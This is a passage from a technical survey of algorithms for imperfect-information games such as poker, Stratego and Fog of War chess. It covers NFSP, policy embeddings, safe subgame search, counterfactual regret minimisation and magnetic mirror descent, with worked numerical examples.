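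Player 1 can guarantee 0.5 by mixing X and Y equally, and player 2's only equilibrium strategy is C. But if the portfolio contains only C, all of player 1's options appear equally good, so player 1 may choose Z, which earns nothing against A or B. Player 1 needs to take A and B into account to recognize that Z is a bad choice, even though player 2 never plays them in equilibrium.

Double oracle can return the same bad portfolio because it stops once it finds an equilibrium. Building a portfolio greedily is also unreliable, because in some games, some portfolios get worse no matter which pure strategy is added. Drabent and colleagues prove that finding the best portfolio of a given size is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP.

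They also propose a method that searches for k mixed strategies such that, for each of player 2's pure strategies, one of the k does at most ε worse than that pure strategy, whatever player 1 plays. This guarantees that the portfolio's exploitability is at most ε. In small versions of Goofspiel, Colonel Blotto and Kuhn poker, these portfolios did at least as well as the best portfolios of pure strategies, which the researchers found by brute force. Double oracle did poorly in Goofspiel and Blotto. However, the new method needs the game's complete payoff matrix, so it does not scale to the large games where portfolios are most useful.

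### Distilling an average into one network

In *neural fictitious self-play* (NFSP), which Heinrich and Silver introduced in 2016, each agent stores two networks instead of a growing collection of policies. A value network learns an approximate best response to the other agents, and an average network learns to imitate all the best responses the agent has played so far.

Before each game, the agent chooses to follow either its best response or its average network. In Heinrich and Silver's experiments, it followed the best response in 10% of games and the average network in 90%. It used the experience from all games to train the value network, but recorded its own actions as training data for the average network only when it followed the best response. If it always followed the average network, it would have no new best-response behaviour to imitate.

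Imitating recorded play weights policies by reach without calculating reach. Suppose policies A and B from the earlier example each play 1,000 games, and only their own actions can keep them from reaching the state in question. Policy A reaches it about 100 times and always calls, while policy B reaches it about 900 times and never calls. A network that matches the records of these games calls there 10% of the time, which is the correct reach-weighted frequency. In NFSP the opponents change during training, which can alter how often each response reaches a state, so the weights are only approximate.

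The records also have to represent all of training evenly. NFSP uses *reservoir sampling*, which gives every past record the same chance of being kept in a fixed-size memory. When Heinrich and Silver instead kept only the most recent actions, training diverged.

Heinrich and Silver tested NFSP on Leduc poker, which has six cards, two betting rounds and one shared card. NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, about what exact fictitious play achieves after 1,000 iterations. DQN, a standard algorithm that learns action values and plays greedily, remained highly exploitable. Even the average of DQN's past behaviour did not approach an equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver attribute this to DQN's training games, which covered a narrow range of situations because the agents always played their latest greedy policies.

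In limit Texas hold'em, a version of NFSP that always took the average network's most likely action lost to the top three programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition by 13.6 to 52.1 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who always folds loses 750. This was a strong result in 2016 for a program that learned without expert poker knowledge. In Rudolph and colleagues' later benchmark, however, neither NFSP nor PSRO outperformed simpler policy-gradient methods.

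### Many policies in one network

Distillation merges the member policies, so the agent can no longer select one of them. *Neural population learning* (NeuPL), which Siqi Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the policies separate but has them share a network. The network takes the information state and a vector, called an *embedding*, that determines which policy it plays. Training otherwise follows PSRO.

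To play a mixture, the agent can draw an embedding before the game and keep it to the end, just as it could keep a random number in the earlier method with noise inputs. Averaging two embeddings is not a substitute, because the network can turn the average into a policy quite different from a mixture of the original two.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, used this property to generate test policies. They trained a NeuPL network with 25 policies per player, then created 1,000 new policies from weighted averages of pairs of embeddings.

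### Can a short vector describe a policy?

NeuPL learns its embeddings together with the policies. Wang and colleagues tried to compute embeddings for policies that already existed. A program that plans ahead may need to reason about many possible opponent policies, and a complete table of action probabilities for each policy soon becomes unwieldy as games get larger. Their table for Kuhn poker has 24 numbers, two for each of the 12 information states. For Leduc poker, with 936 information states and three actions, it has 2,808.

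They compared several *encoders*, which turn a policy into a vector:

- A *weight autoencoder* compresses the policy network's weights and tries to reconstruct them.
- A *functional encoder* also starts from the weights, but tries to reconstruct the network's action probabilities.
- A *trajectory encoder* looks only at records of games. It learns to give similar vectors to two games by the same policy against different opponents, and different vectors to games by different policies.
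- An earlier encoder by Grover and colleagues also uses game records, but learns both to imitate the policy and to distinguish it from others.

The researchers tested whether the vectors contained useful information by training linear predictors to estimate payoffs from them. The table shows how much each encoder reduced the mean squared error compared with always guessing the average payoff. Negative numbers mean the predictions were worse than this guess.

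| Input to the predictor | Kuhn, against a random player | Leduc, against a random player | Kuhn, against another policy | Leduc, against another policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | −16.9% | −10.3% | −6.9% | −3.6% |
| Weight autoencoder | 0.0% | 0.0% | −10.0% | −5.1% |
| Functional encoder | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Trajectory encoder | 71.1% | 27.8% | 47.2% | 8.6% |
| Grover encoder | 72.4% | 32.3% | 51.6% | 18.7% |
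| Full probability table | 71.9% | 22.0% | 78.0% | ran out of memory |

The weights were a poor starting point because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the policy. The policy networks had three hidden layers of 256 neurons, so even a Kuhn poker policy had more than 130,000 weights, although 12 probabilities describe it completely.

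Among the game-record encoders, Grover's was better at predicting payoffs and the trajectory encoder was better at identifying players. To test identification, a linear classifier was given five games from each of 500 policies and used to predict which policy had played a new game. In Leduc poker, it was right 57.8% of the time with the trajectory encoder and 38.9% with Grover's. In Kuhn poker, it was right 47.9% and 25.7% of the time, respectively. Random guessing would be right 0.2% of the time.

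Most of these policies were untrained, randomly initialised networks. When the researchers used PSRO policies for Kuhn poker, the trajectory encoder's improvement in predicting payoffs against a random player fell from 71.1% to 20.4%. PSRO did not converge reliably in Leduc poker within their computing budget, so they could not repeat the comparison there.

NeuPL's embeddings also did well on some tests. In Leduc poker, they reduced the error by 79.5% when predicting how much a policy loses to a best response, while the weight autoencoder did worse than guessing the average. But Wang and colleagues caution against comparing NeuPL with the other methods, because it used a different population of policies. The NeuPL policies' losses varied much less, so guessing the average gave an error of 0.035 for them, compared with 1.440 for the policies in the weight autoencoder's test.

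Recognising an opponent was also much easier than exploiting one. Wang and colleagues used the trajectory embeddings to choose a response to each new opponent from a library of 450 policies. In a small version of the bluffing game Liar's Dice, these responses earned 0.351 on average, compared with 0.343 for always using the library's best all-round policy and 0.538 for the best possible choice against each opponent. In Leduc poker, the gain over the best all-round policy was not statistically significant. Training a better measure of similarity between embeddings did not help in Liar's Dice, so the researchers concluded that the embeddings lacked the information needed to exploit an opponent.

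## Can a strategy be computed during play instead of stored?

The agents described so far finish their strategy before the game starts and only look it up during play. A program can instead compute much of its strategy during the game, as chess programs do when they search ahead from the current position. It usually starts from a stored strategy, the *blueprint*, and refines the part that matters for the next move. The agent's policy is then whatever its networks and search procedure together would produce at each information state. Such a policy can cover far more situations than anyone could store, but nobody writes it out in full. So to calculate its exploitability in small games, Kubicek and colleagues had to run the search at every decision point and merge the results into one strategy.

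In chess, the rest of the game from any position is a game in itself, called a *subgame*, and a program can solve it regardless of how the position arose. In a game with hidden information, the program also needs probabilities for what is hidden. If it bases these on a guess about how the opponent has played, searching can make its strategy worse.

### Solving from a fixed belief

In the modified matching pennies game, player 1's subgame has two possible positions once player 2 has chosen a side and covered the coin. As we saw earlier, all of player 1's strategies earn the same against player 2's equilibrium strategy. A program that solves the subgame by assuming player 2 plays that strategy can therefore return any player 1 strategy, including "always heads", which is highly exploitable.

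A slightly wrong belief causes the same problem. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever either player chooses scissors. In equilibrium, both players choose rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20% of the time. If the program estimates that the opponent chose rock with probability 40.01% and paper with 39.99%, always playing paper is a best response. But if the program does that, an opponent who knows how it works can choose scissors and win two points every time.

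Search of this kind is *unsafe*, meaning its result can be more exploitable than the blueprint. A *safe* method guarantees a result no more exploitable than the blueprint. Unsafe search can still play well, and Brown and colleagues note that all earlier search-based agents for hidden-information games relied on it at least partly.

### Public belief states

The program also has to search hands other than the one it holds. Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, give the example of a poker player with two kings. If the program searches only the deals in which it has two kings, the simulated opponent always faces two kings and learns to play as if the cards were face up. In Kuhn poker, such an opponent would fold the queen to every bet from a king. To avoid this, the search has to cover every deal consistent with the public information.

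Brown and colleagues explain the idea with a game in which each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. Suppose the players cannot see their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn, the player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, 156 numbers in all. The referee looks at the player's card and picks an action at random using the probabilities announced for that card. Because all the players hear the announcements, they can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each card after each action.

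Neither player now knows anything the other does not, so this is a game of perfect information. It is strategically identical to the original game, provided the players know each other's policies. Its positions are *public belief states*, which consist of the public observations and a probability for each card each player might hold, for a total of 104 probabilities in this example. In any Kuhn poker equilibrium with *a* above zero, the public belief state after an opening bet assigns probability 1/4 to player 1 holding the jack and 3/4 to player 1 holding the king.

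In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a single value, unlike an ordinary position with hidden cards. The program can therefore search only a few moves ahead and use a network to estimate the value of what follows. The network takes the beliefs as input and returns a value for each hand each player might hold.

DeepStack, which reached expert level in two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, used such a network. Its developers trained the network on randomly generated belief states, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones. Their own program, ReBeL, learned from the belief states that came up when it played itself. In a shortened version of hold'em, this training produced a strategy about as exploitable as one from 125 passes of a standard algorithm over that whole game, while a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing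 useful. ReBeL also beat Dong Kim, a top professional, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. Student of Games (2023) used one algorithm for games with and without hidden information, and extended its search tree while solving it.

### The resolving gadget

In self-play, the program knows both policies and can calculate the beliefs exactly. A real opponent announces nothing. The *resolving gadget*, which Burch, Johanson and Bowling introduced in 2014, lets the program search without assuming anything about how the opponent has played:

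1. The program weights the possible starting positions of the subgame by the chance events and its own past choices, leaving out the opponent's choices.
2. At each starting position, the opponent can either continue into the subgame or stop and take a fixed payoff. This payoff is what the opponent could get from there with a best response to the blueprint.
3. The program solves the enlarged game and uses its part of the solution for the next move.

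In the modified matching pennies game, suppose player 1's blueprint is the equilibrium strategy. Player 2 can then stop and lose 2/3, whichever side the coin shows. If player 1 always shows heads, player 2 stops after heads, where continuing would lose 1, and continues after tails, where it loses nothing. Player 1 then earns 2/3 in one position and 0 in the other. If player 1 instead shows heads two times in three, it earns 2/3 in both positions, and no other strategy does as well. Adding the option to stop therefore recovers the probabilities that the fixed belief alone did not determine.

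In general, if the program plays an exact equilibrium of the gadget game in the subgame and the blueprint everywhere else, its strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. This guarantee requires the subgame to include every position that the players' common knowledge does not rule out. If the program searches again at a later move, it also has to start from the strategy it computed earlier.

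A safe search may not improve the blueprint. Suppose player 1's blueprint is to show heads half the time, which has an exploitability of 1/6. In the search, player 2 can stop and lose 1/2 after choosing heads or 1 after choosing tails. Player 1 has to show heads at least half the time to earn at least 1/2 in the first case, and at most half the time to earn at least 1 in the second. Only the blueprint meets both conditions, so the search returns it unchanged.

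Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, describe two refinements that together solve this problem. The first, *reach subgame solving*, takes account of the opponent's earlier mistakes. Against a fair coin, showing tails costs player 2 an extra 1/2, so player 1 can afford to give this amount back. The payment for stopping after tails falls from 1 to 1/2, and any frequency of heads between 1/2 and 3/4 becomes safe. The second refinement, the *maxmargin* gadget, chooses the strategy whose smallest improvement over the fixed payoffs is as large as possible. If player 1 shows heads with probability x, the improvements are

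x − 1/2 after heads, and 2(1 − x) − 1/2 after tails

The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at x = 2/3, which is the exact equilibrium.

### Stopping at a random iteration

ReBeL's search is safe without a gadget. Brown and colleagues observed that a search doesn't have to return an equilibrium strategy every time, as long as the strategies it returns average out to one. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium plays rock 40% of the time, so a search can return "always rock" 40% of the time.

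ReBeL's search algorithms improve a strategy over many iterations, and it is the average over the iterations that approaches an equilibrium. ReBeL picks one iteration at random, plays that iteration's strategy, and assumes that the opponent's policy came from the same iteration. In the earlier example of fictitious play, player 1 showed heads in 13 of the first 20 rounds. A program that stopped after one of those rounds, chosen at random, would show heads 65% of the time, close to the equilibrium frequency, even though each round's strategy was to show only one side of the coin.

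The choice of iteration must stay secret, like the seeds discussed earlier. Brown and colleagues prove that ReBeL then plays an approximate equilibrium even if it does not know the opponent's policy. Their error bound grows with the value network's largest error, and part of the bound shrinks with more iterations. The proof assumes that training has made the network accurate for every belief state the search might need, which no real training run ensures. It also covers only two-player zero-sum games. The random draw may select an early iteration with a very poor strategy, so Brown and colleagues recommend algorithms that give early iterations little or no weight.

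### Too many possibilities to list

Each player in Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, so a public belief state fits easily in a computer's memory, as do the roughly 1.6 million combinations of two hands. Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces, so no computer could store even one belief state for it.

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their pieces can move to. A player often has to consider up to a million positions, which a program can list. A safe search would have to cover a far larger set, because it also includes positions that the player has ruled out. The opponent may not know that the player has ruled them out, or may wonder whether the player knows what the opponent knows. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions, each after two moves by both sides, that look unrelated but are connected by nine steps of such reasoning. They estimate that the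 full set can contain more than 10¹⁸ positions.

Recent programs avoid listing all the possibilities by sampling them, ignoring the more remote ones, or grouping similar ones, but each of these shortcuts weakens the guarantee.

### Ataraxos

Before each move, Ataraxos uses a *belief network* to generate possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, one piece at a time, as the setup network does. The program then tries each candidate move in the sampled positions and plays on for up to 40 moves, counting both sides, with the move network choosing for both players. It averages the value estimates of the positions it reaches and uses the averages to make one further training update, which applies only to the current decision. It then draws its move from the updated probabilities. With 1,000 simulated continuations, this takes about 1.26 seconds on one graphics processor.

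The update includes two penalties, one for moving away from the move network's probabilities and one for moving away from a *magnet*, a fixed reference policy (the next section gives the formula). Sokota and colleagues measured what each part of the search contributes:

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search without the magnet penalty | 2174 |
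| Search with beliefs that assume a random opponent | 2148 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the move network | 1733 |

The 95% confidence intervals of the full search and the two versions below it overlap, so their order is uncertain. The effect in the last row is much larger. The simulations measure how well moves do when the move network plays both sides, so without the penalty, the search exploits quirks of that network that other opponents don't share. The program made the same error on a smaller scale in rock-paper-scissors, when it replied to one estimated strategy as if it were certain.

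The belief network learned from games that Ataraxos played against itself, so it too models the opponent as playing like Ataraxos. The search is therefore unsafe in the strict sense. A single update can change the policy only by a limited amount, which limits both any increase in exploitability and the benefit of the search. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that more computing time cannot improve the search beyond what one update can achieve.

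### Obscuro

Zhang and Sandholm's program for Fog of War chess, Obscuro, stores no strategy for the full game. It keeps a list of the positions that are possible given what it has seen. It also keeps the search tree from its previous move and uses that tree's strategy as the blueprint. At each move, if the tree contains too few of the listed positions, Obscuro adds a few hundred from the list. It alternates between solving and extending the tree, and it evaluates the positions at the edge of the tree with Stockfish, an engine for ordinary chess.

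Obscuro searches only positions that are possible given its own information and positions that, given that information, the opponent might consider possible. In three-card Kuhn poker, for example, if player 1 holds the king, player 2 has the jack or the queen. Player 2 may suspect that player 1 has the other of those two cards, so player 1's search also includes the two deals in which that is true. It leaves out both deals in which player 2 has the king.

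These deals still affect the solution. Without them, a bluff with the jack can never face the king, so it looks less risky than it is. To deter the bluff, player 2 would have to call with the queen two times in three, instead of one in three as in the real game. Zhang and Sandholm accept that their method has no worst-case guarantee. The previous program that used a similar shortcut came with an example in which searching weakened the strategy. They argue that the shortcut is usually sound in practice, and that no safe alternative is feasible in a game of this size. They also note that safety is hard to define for Obscuro, because there is no full-game blueprint to compare it with.

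Obscuro plays the strategy from the last iteration of its search, although theory guarantees convergence only for the average strategy across iterations. One reason Zhang and Sandholm give is similar to ReBeL's use of a randomly chosen iteration. Obscuro's search runs for a set time, and processor speed varies, so it stops at a slightly different iteration each time, which mixes the last few strategies.

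The program scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program. Running on a desktop computer with six processor cores, it also won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human player and lost the other four. More search time helped, but with diminishing returns. With an eighth of a second per move, the program scored 56.4% against a version of itself with a sixteenth of a second, while with 16 seconds it scored 52.3% against a version with 8. These results show that the search is strong against the opponents it faced, but they don't measure how much a best response could win against it.

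### A learned model of the game

The programs above need the rules of the game to simulate future moves. Kubíček and Lisý's method, LAMIR, instead learns a model of the game from recorded games. One network turns each information state into a short list of numbers, another predicts how these numbers change after both players act, and a third predicts which actions are legal.

To keep the search small, LAMIR also learns to sort the information states that share the same public information into at most L groups per player, and it treats all states in a group alike. The designer chooses what makes two information states similar, for example whether they allow the same actions or whether a trained policy acts the same way in them. The search looks ahead a fixed number of moves, then lets each player choose among several variations of the trained policy. A network estimates the payoff of each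 combination of choices.

In versions of Goofspiel with hidden bids, some decisions involve more than 10¹⁸ possible states. Kubíček and Lisý had LAMIR play against separately trained networks that didn't use search. LAMIR won 54% to 62% of games with 10 cards, 58% to 61% with 13, and 62% to 80% with 15, depending on how it grouped the information states.

If L is large enough to give every information state its own group, and the networks are accurate enough, LAMIR comes close to a perfect model of the game. With fewer groups, the simulated players can forget things they once knew, so the search has the imperfect-recall problems described earlier. Its solving algorithm is still known to converge in some such games, including Goofspiel, but Kubíček and Lisý say that Stratego, Battleship and dark chess do not meet the condition for this result. LAMIR also does not model chance events such as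 the deal of the cards, so it is not suited to poker.

### Training during play

Kubicek and colleagues extend Ataraxos's approach from one update to many. At each decision, their program samples possible positions from a belief network and trains its policy further from those positions, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm that produced the blueprint. They call this *test-time reinforcement learning*.

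They tested it with and without a resolving gadget. For the gadget, they gave the opponent a small temporary network that decides whether to continue or stop at each sampled position. Positions where the opponent rarely continues have little influence on the training. Using this network avoids listing the subgame's positions, as building the gadget game explicitly would require, but the gadget's guarantee holds only if the training converges, which it may not do in a few seconds. The theorem also requires the fixed payoffs to be best-response values, but here they are estimates from the trained value network, which assumes that both players follow the blueprint.

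Without the gadget, the program relies on a magnet for protection. A magnet fixed at the blueprint penalises training for moving away from it. In the modified matching pennies game, with the equilibrium as both blueprint and belief, player 1's replies all earn the same, so the penalty breaks the tie in favour of the blueprint. Suppose the belief is instead that player 2 shows heads 70% of the time. Without a penalty, player 1 would always show heads. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the best compromise is to show heads about 77% of the time, with an exploitability of 0.20. With a weight of 1, it is to show heads 69% of the time, with an exploitability of 0.04.

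Kubicek and colleagues prove a general bound for this kind of protection. Let ε be the combined exploitability of the two players' blueprint strategies, η the penalty weight, and R the largest payoff in absolute terms. If the players solve the game with the penalty in place, the combined exploitability of the result is at most

ε + R √(4ε/η)

A perfect blueprint, with ε = 0, therefore cannot get worse. For other blueprints, the bound can be loose. In the modified matching pennies game, where R = 2, a blueprint with ε = 0.01 and a penalty weight of 0.2 gives a bound of 0.90. Reducing ε to 0.0001 lowers the bound to 0.09.

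The proof assumes that the magnet stays fixed and that training reaches the equilibrium of the penalised game. It also treats strategies as mixtures of complete plans or as realisation plans, whereas a network stores separate action probabilities at each information state. Most importantly, the proof applies to the whole game. If the program solves only a subgame from a fixed belief, the bound holds within that subgame, but exploitability in the full game can exceed it.

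The experiments broadly matched the theory. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, where the blueprints were already close to equilibrium, a fixed magnet kept the strategy near the blueprint, while a magnet that moved during training let it drift towards an exploitable best response. In small versions of Goofspiel, Leduc poker and Battleship, every method improved highly exploitable blueprints, and the resolving gadget improved them most. But with the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc poker, the gadget, which is meant to be safe, slightly increased exploitability. Kubicek and colleagues suspect that training was too short and that errors in the sampled positions and estimated payoffs added noise.

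For larger versions of Battleship and Goofspiel, Kubicek and colleagues could only test the search in matches against blueprints from other training runs, which received the same extra computing time for ordinary training. The search won more than 80% of games in Battleship. All of the longer training methods beat the single-update search that Ataraxos uses, but the researchers did not test them in Stratego or against Ataraxos itself. The unsafe version often did better than the gadget in these matches, which measure success against one opponent, not exploitability.

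The program also has to discard what it learns after each game. All information states share the same network weights, so training for one subgame changes the policy in others. When Kubicek and colleagues kept the updated weights for later games, overall play got worse, so they restored the blueprint after every game.

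## How does training arrive at the right probabilities?

An agent that trains by self-play learns its probabilities by playing against an opponent that is also learning. If the agent only shifts probability towards whichever action currently earns more, it usually fails to reach an equilibrium in games with hidden information, however long it trains. Two common remedies are to average all the policies that training produces and to add a penalty that keeps the policy near a reference policy.

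### Why naive self-play goes in circles

Suppose both players in the modified matching pennies game start by showing heads with probability 1/2. After each round, each player calculates d, how much more heads would earn than tails against the opponent's current probabilities. The player then multiplies the odds of showing heads by e^(βd), where β is the step size. In a softmax policy, this adds βd to the logit for heads. Policy-gradient algorithms do something similar but estimate d from sampled games.

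If player 1 shows heads with probability x and player 2 with probability y, then

d = y − 2(1 − y) = 3y − 2 for player 1

d = 2(1 − x) − x = 2 − 3x for player 2

At the start, d is −1/2 for player 1 and +1/2 for player 2. With β = 1, player 1's odds of heads fall from 1 to 0.61, a probability of 38%, while player 2's probability rises to 62%. Here is how the process continues:

| Round | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | Exploitability of player 1 |
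|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 62% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 8 | 98% | 77% | 0.62 |
| 12 | 77% | 8% | 0.21 |
| 16 | 1% | 86% | 0.66 |

In round 4, player 1 is close to the equilibrium frequency of 67%. But player 2 is showing heads far too often, so player 1 gains by moving further towards heads, and overshoots. Player 2 then switches to tails, and player 1 follows. With infinitely small steps, the players would move around the equilibrium in a closed loop. With steps of any fixed size, they spiral outwards. Rudolph and colleagues note that policy-gradient methods in naive self-play generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically.

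### Why the average converges

The policies in the table swing widely, but both players average 59% heads over rounds 0 to 16. Player 1's average strategy has an exploitability of 0.07, compared with 0.66 for its latest policy.

The reason has to do with *regret*, which is how much more a player would have earned by using the best single strategy in every round. After T rounds, the players' regrets are

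R₁ = max_x′ Σ u(x′, yₜ) − Σ u(xₜ, yₜ)

R₂ = Σ u(xₜ, yₜ) − min_y′ Σ u(xₜ, y′)

When we add these, the payoffs the players actually received cancel out. Dividing by T and writing x̄ and ȳ for the average strategies gives

(R₁ + R₂)/T = max_x′ u(x′, ȳ) − min_y′ u(x̄, y′)

The right-hand side is the NashConv of the average strategies, so if both regrets grow more slowly than the number of rounds, the average strategies approach an equilibrium. The equation does not apply to the latest policies, which can keep cycling without converging.

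Going from the sums to the averages requires the payoff to be linear in each player's strategy. In a game with several moves, the average at each decision point must therefore weight each policy by the probability that the player's own moves under that policy lead there, as in fictitious play.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, keeps a separate regret for every action at every information state. Rudolph and colleagues call it the gold standard for games small enough to store in a table.

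CFR evaluates an action by its *counterfactual value*. For action a at information state s, this is

v(s, a) = Σ_h ρ(h) q(h, a)

The sum runs over the situations h that share the information state. The weight ρ(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead to h, and q(h, a) is the player's expected payoff after taking action a in h. The weight leaves out the player's own earlier choices, so the player can still learn what to do at states its current policy avoids.

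Each pass through the game has four steps:

1. The algorithm computes the counterfactual value of every action under the current policies.
2. It adds v(s, a) − Σ_b π(b | s) v(s, b) to the stored regret of each action, where π is the player's current policy.
3. It sets the next policy by regret matching, which makes the probabilities proportional to the positive regrets.
4. It adds the current policy, weighted by own reach, to a running average.

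For example, suppose both players in Kuhn poker start by choosing every action with probability 1/2. When player 1 holds the jack, opening with a bet loses 0.5 chips on average. Checking loses 1.25, partly because player 1 still calls half of player 2's later bets. Player 1 is dealt the jack with probability 1/3, so the counterfactual values are −1/6 for betting and −5/12 for checking. The current policy averages −7/24, so the regrets are +1/8 for betting and −1/8 for checking. Player 1 therefore always bets the jack in the second pass.

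By then, player 2 calls every bet with the queen or the king, and player 1 folds the jack after checking. Betting the jack now loses two chips and checking loses one. The regret for checking rises by 1/3 to 5/24, while the regret for betting stays at 1/8. In the third pass, player 1 bets the jack with probability

(1/8) / (1/8 + 5/24) = 3/8

The probability of bluffing has gone from 1/2 to 1 to 3/8. It can keep changing, but the average policy approaches an equilibrium, in which this probability is at most 1/3.

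Updating each information state separately is enough because a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information states. Regret matching keeps each of these regrets within a constant multiple of √T after T passes. The NashConv of the average policies therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, so quadrupling the number of passes halves the bound.

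Averaging policies is less convenient with neural networks because, as Masaka, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games*, each policy in the average may require storing a separate network. Neural versions of CFR avoid this by approximating the average, but the approximation adds errors.

### Can the last policy converge instead?

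Averaging would be unnecessary if the last policy converged to an equilibrium. *Optimistic* algorithms are designed to make it converge by counting the latest payoffs twice, which in effect predicts that the next round will resemble the last one. This reduces the cycling, but convergence can still be very slow.

*On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of convergence. In *last-iterate* convergence, the policies themselves approach equilibrium. In *random-iterate* convergence, a policy drawn at random from all of training is close to equilibrium on average. In *best-iterate* convergence, at least one of the policies produced so far is close to equilibrium.

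They studied optimistic multiplicative weights, which is the update from the matching pennies example with the latest payoffs counted twice. Their hardest cases are games with two actions per player, in which one player should choose one action with a tiny probability, roughly δ. At some point in training, the algorithm's policies stay far from equilibrium for about 1/δ consecutive rounds. This period gets longer as δ gets smaller, so no single rate of last-iterate convergence covers all such games.

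The best policy does better. In games of this size whose equilibrium uses every action, Cai and colleagues prove that its NashConv shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/6), up to a constant. But to find this policy, a developer would have to measure the exploitability of many candidates, which is rarely possible in a large game. Masaka and colleagues add that optimistic algorithms often become unstable when they estimate payoffs from sampled games.

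### Magnetic mirror descent

The other remedy is to change the objective so that the players no longer cycle. *Magnetic mirror descent*, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds two penalties to the expected payoff. Both use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(π, ρ) = Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a)/ρ(a))

It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. At each step, the algorithm chooses the policy π that maximises

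Σ_a π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/β) KL(π, πₜ)

Here q(a) is the value of action a, ρ is the magnet and πₜ is the current policy. The weight α, called the *temperature*, determines how strongly the magnet pulls. The last term limits the size of the update.

To find the maximum, we take the derivative with respect to each π(a). Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivatives have to equal a common constant:

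q(a) − α ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) − (1/β) ln(π(a)/πₜ(a)) = constant

Solving for π(a) gives the next policy, up to a factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) ρ(a)^(αβ) e^(βq(a))]^(1/(1+αβ))

With α = 0, this is the naive update. If the magnet is a fair coin, the logit for heads in the modified matching pennies game changes to

new logit = (old logit + βd) / (1 + αβ)

The update differs from naive self-play only in dividing by 1 + αβ, which pulls the logit back towards zero at every step. With α = β = 1, both players' probabilities come within half a percentage point of a resting point after eight rounds.

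However, the resting point is not the equilibrium. The logits stop changing when each equals d/α:

ln(x/(1 − x)) = (3y − 2)/α

ln(y/(1 − y)) = (2 − 3x)/α

Solving these equations numerically gives:

| Temperature α | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | Exploitability of player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 63.8% | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 64.1% | 68.6% | 0.03 |
| Nash equilibrium | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 |

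At the higher temperature, player 1 is even more exploitable than with a fair coin. The lower temperature brings both players much closer to equilibrium but requires smaller steps. With α = 0.1, the players spiral in towards the resting point only if β is less than about 0.46, and with larger steps they spiral away from it as before.

### Removing the bias

One way to remove the bias is *annealing*, gradually lowering the temperature during training. The example shows why the step size should fall along with the temperature. A high temperature at the start allows large, stable steps, and a low temperature at the end leaves little bias.

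The alternative is to keep the temperature fixed and move the magnets. Once the policies settle, the algorithm makes them the new magnets and continues training. The results below are for matching pennies with α = 1, assuming the players reach the resting point before each magnet update. The distance is the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy, summed over both players.

| Resting points reached | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | Distance to equilibrium |
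|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.113 |
| 1 | 47.8% | 63.8% | 0.074 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 72.9% | 0.051 |
| 4 | 66.8% | 76.6% | 0.026 |
| 8 | 70.7% | 63.0% | 0.007 |

The frequencies still overshoot, but the distance shrinks every time. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the distance always keeps shrinking until the policies reach an equilibrium. The magnet stops moving only at an equilibrium, because a policy that is already optimal against the opponent gains nothing by moving away from its magnet.

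*Regularised Nash Dynamics* (R-NaD), which Julien Perolat and colleagues developed in 2021, also moves the magnet, but it puts the penalty in the game's rewards. As Kubicek and colleagues write it, a player who takes action a at information state s pays

α ln(π(a | s)/ρ(a | s))

and the opponent receives the same amount, which keeps the game zero-sum. If the magnet is a fair coin and the policy shows heads 80% of the time, the player pays 0.47α for showing heads and receives 0.92α for showing tails. On average, the player pays 0.19α, which is α times the KL divergence. DeepMind used R-NaD in 2022 to train DeepNash, an earlier Stratego agent.

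### What the proofs cover

CFR's guarantee applies to behavioural strategies, but only to their reach-weighted average. Kubicek and colleagues note that the earlier proofs for magnetic mirror descent and R-NaD cover mixed or sequence-form strategies. Annealing the temperature or moving the magnet then leads to an equilibrium.

Yu and colleagues' theorem is about mixed strategies and assumes that some equilibrium gives every pure strategy positive probability. Kuhn poker has no such equilibrium, because no optimal strategy ever folds the king. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the resting point each time before the magnet moves.

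A neural policy is instead a behavioural strategy, so the expected payoff contains products of the player's own probabilities. This payoff can therefore have misleading flat spots or peaks, even against a fixed opponent, and the earlier proofs don't apply.

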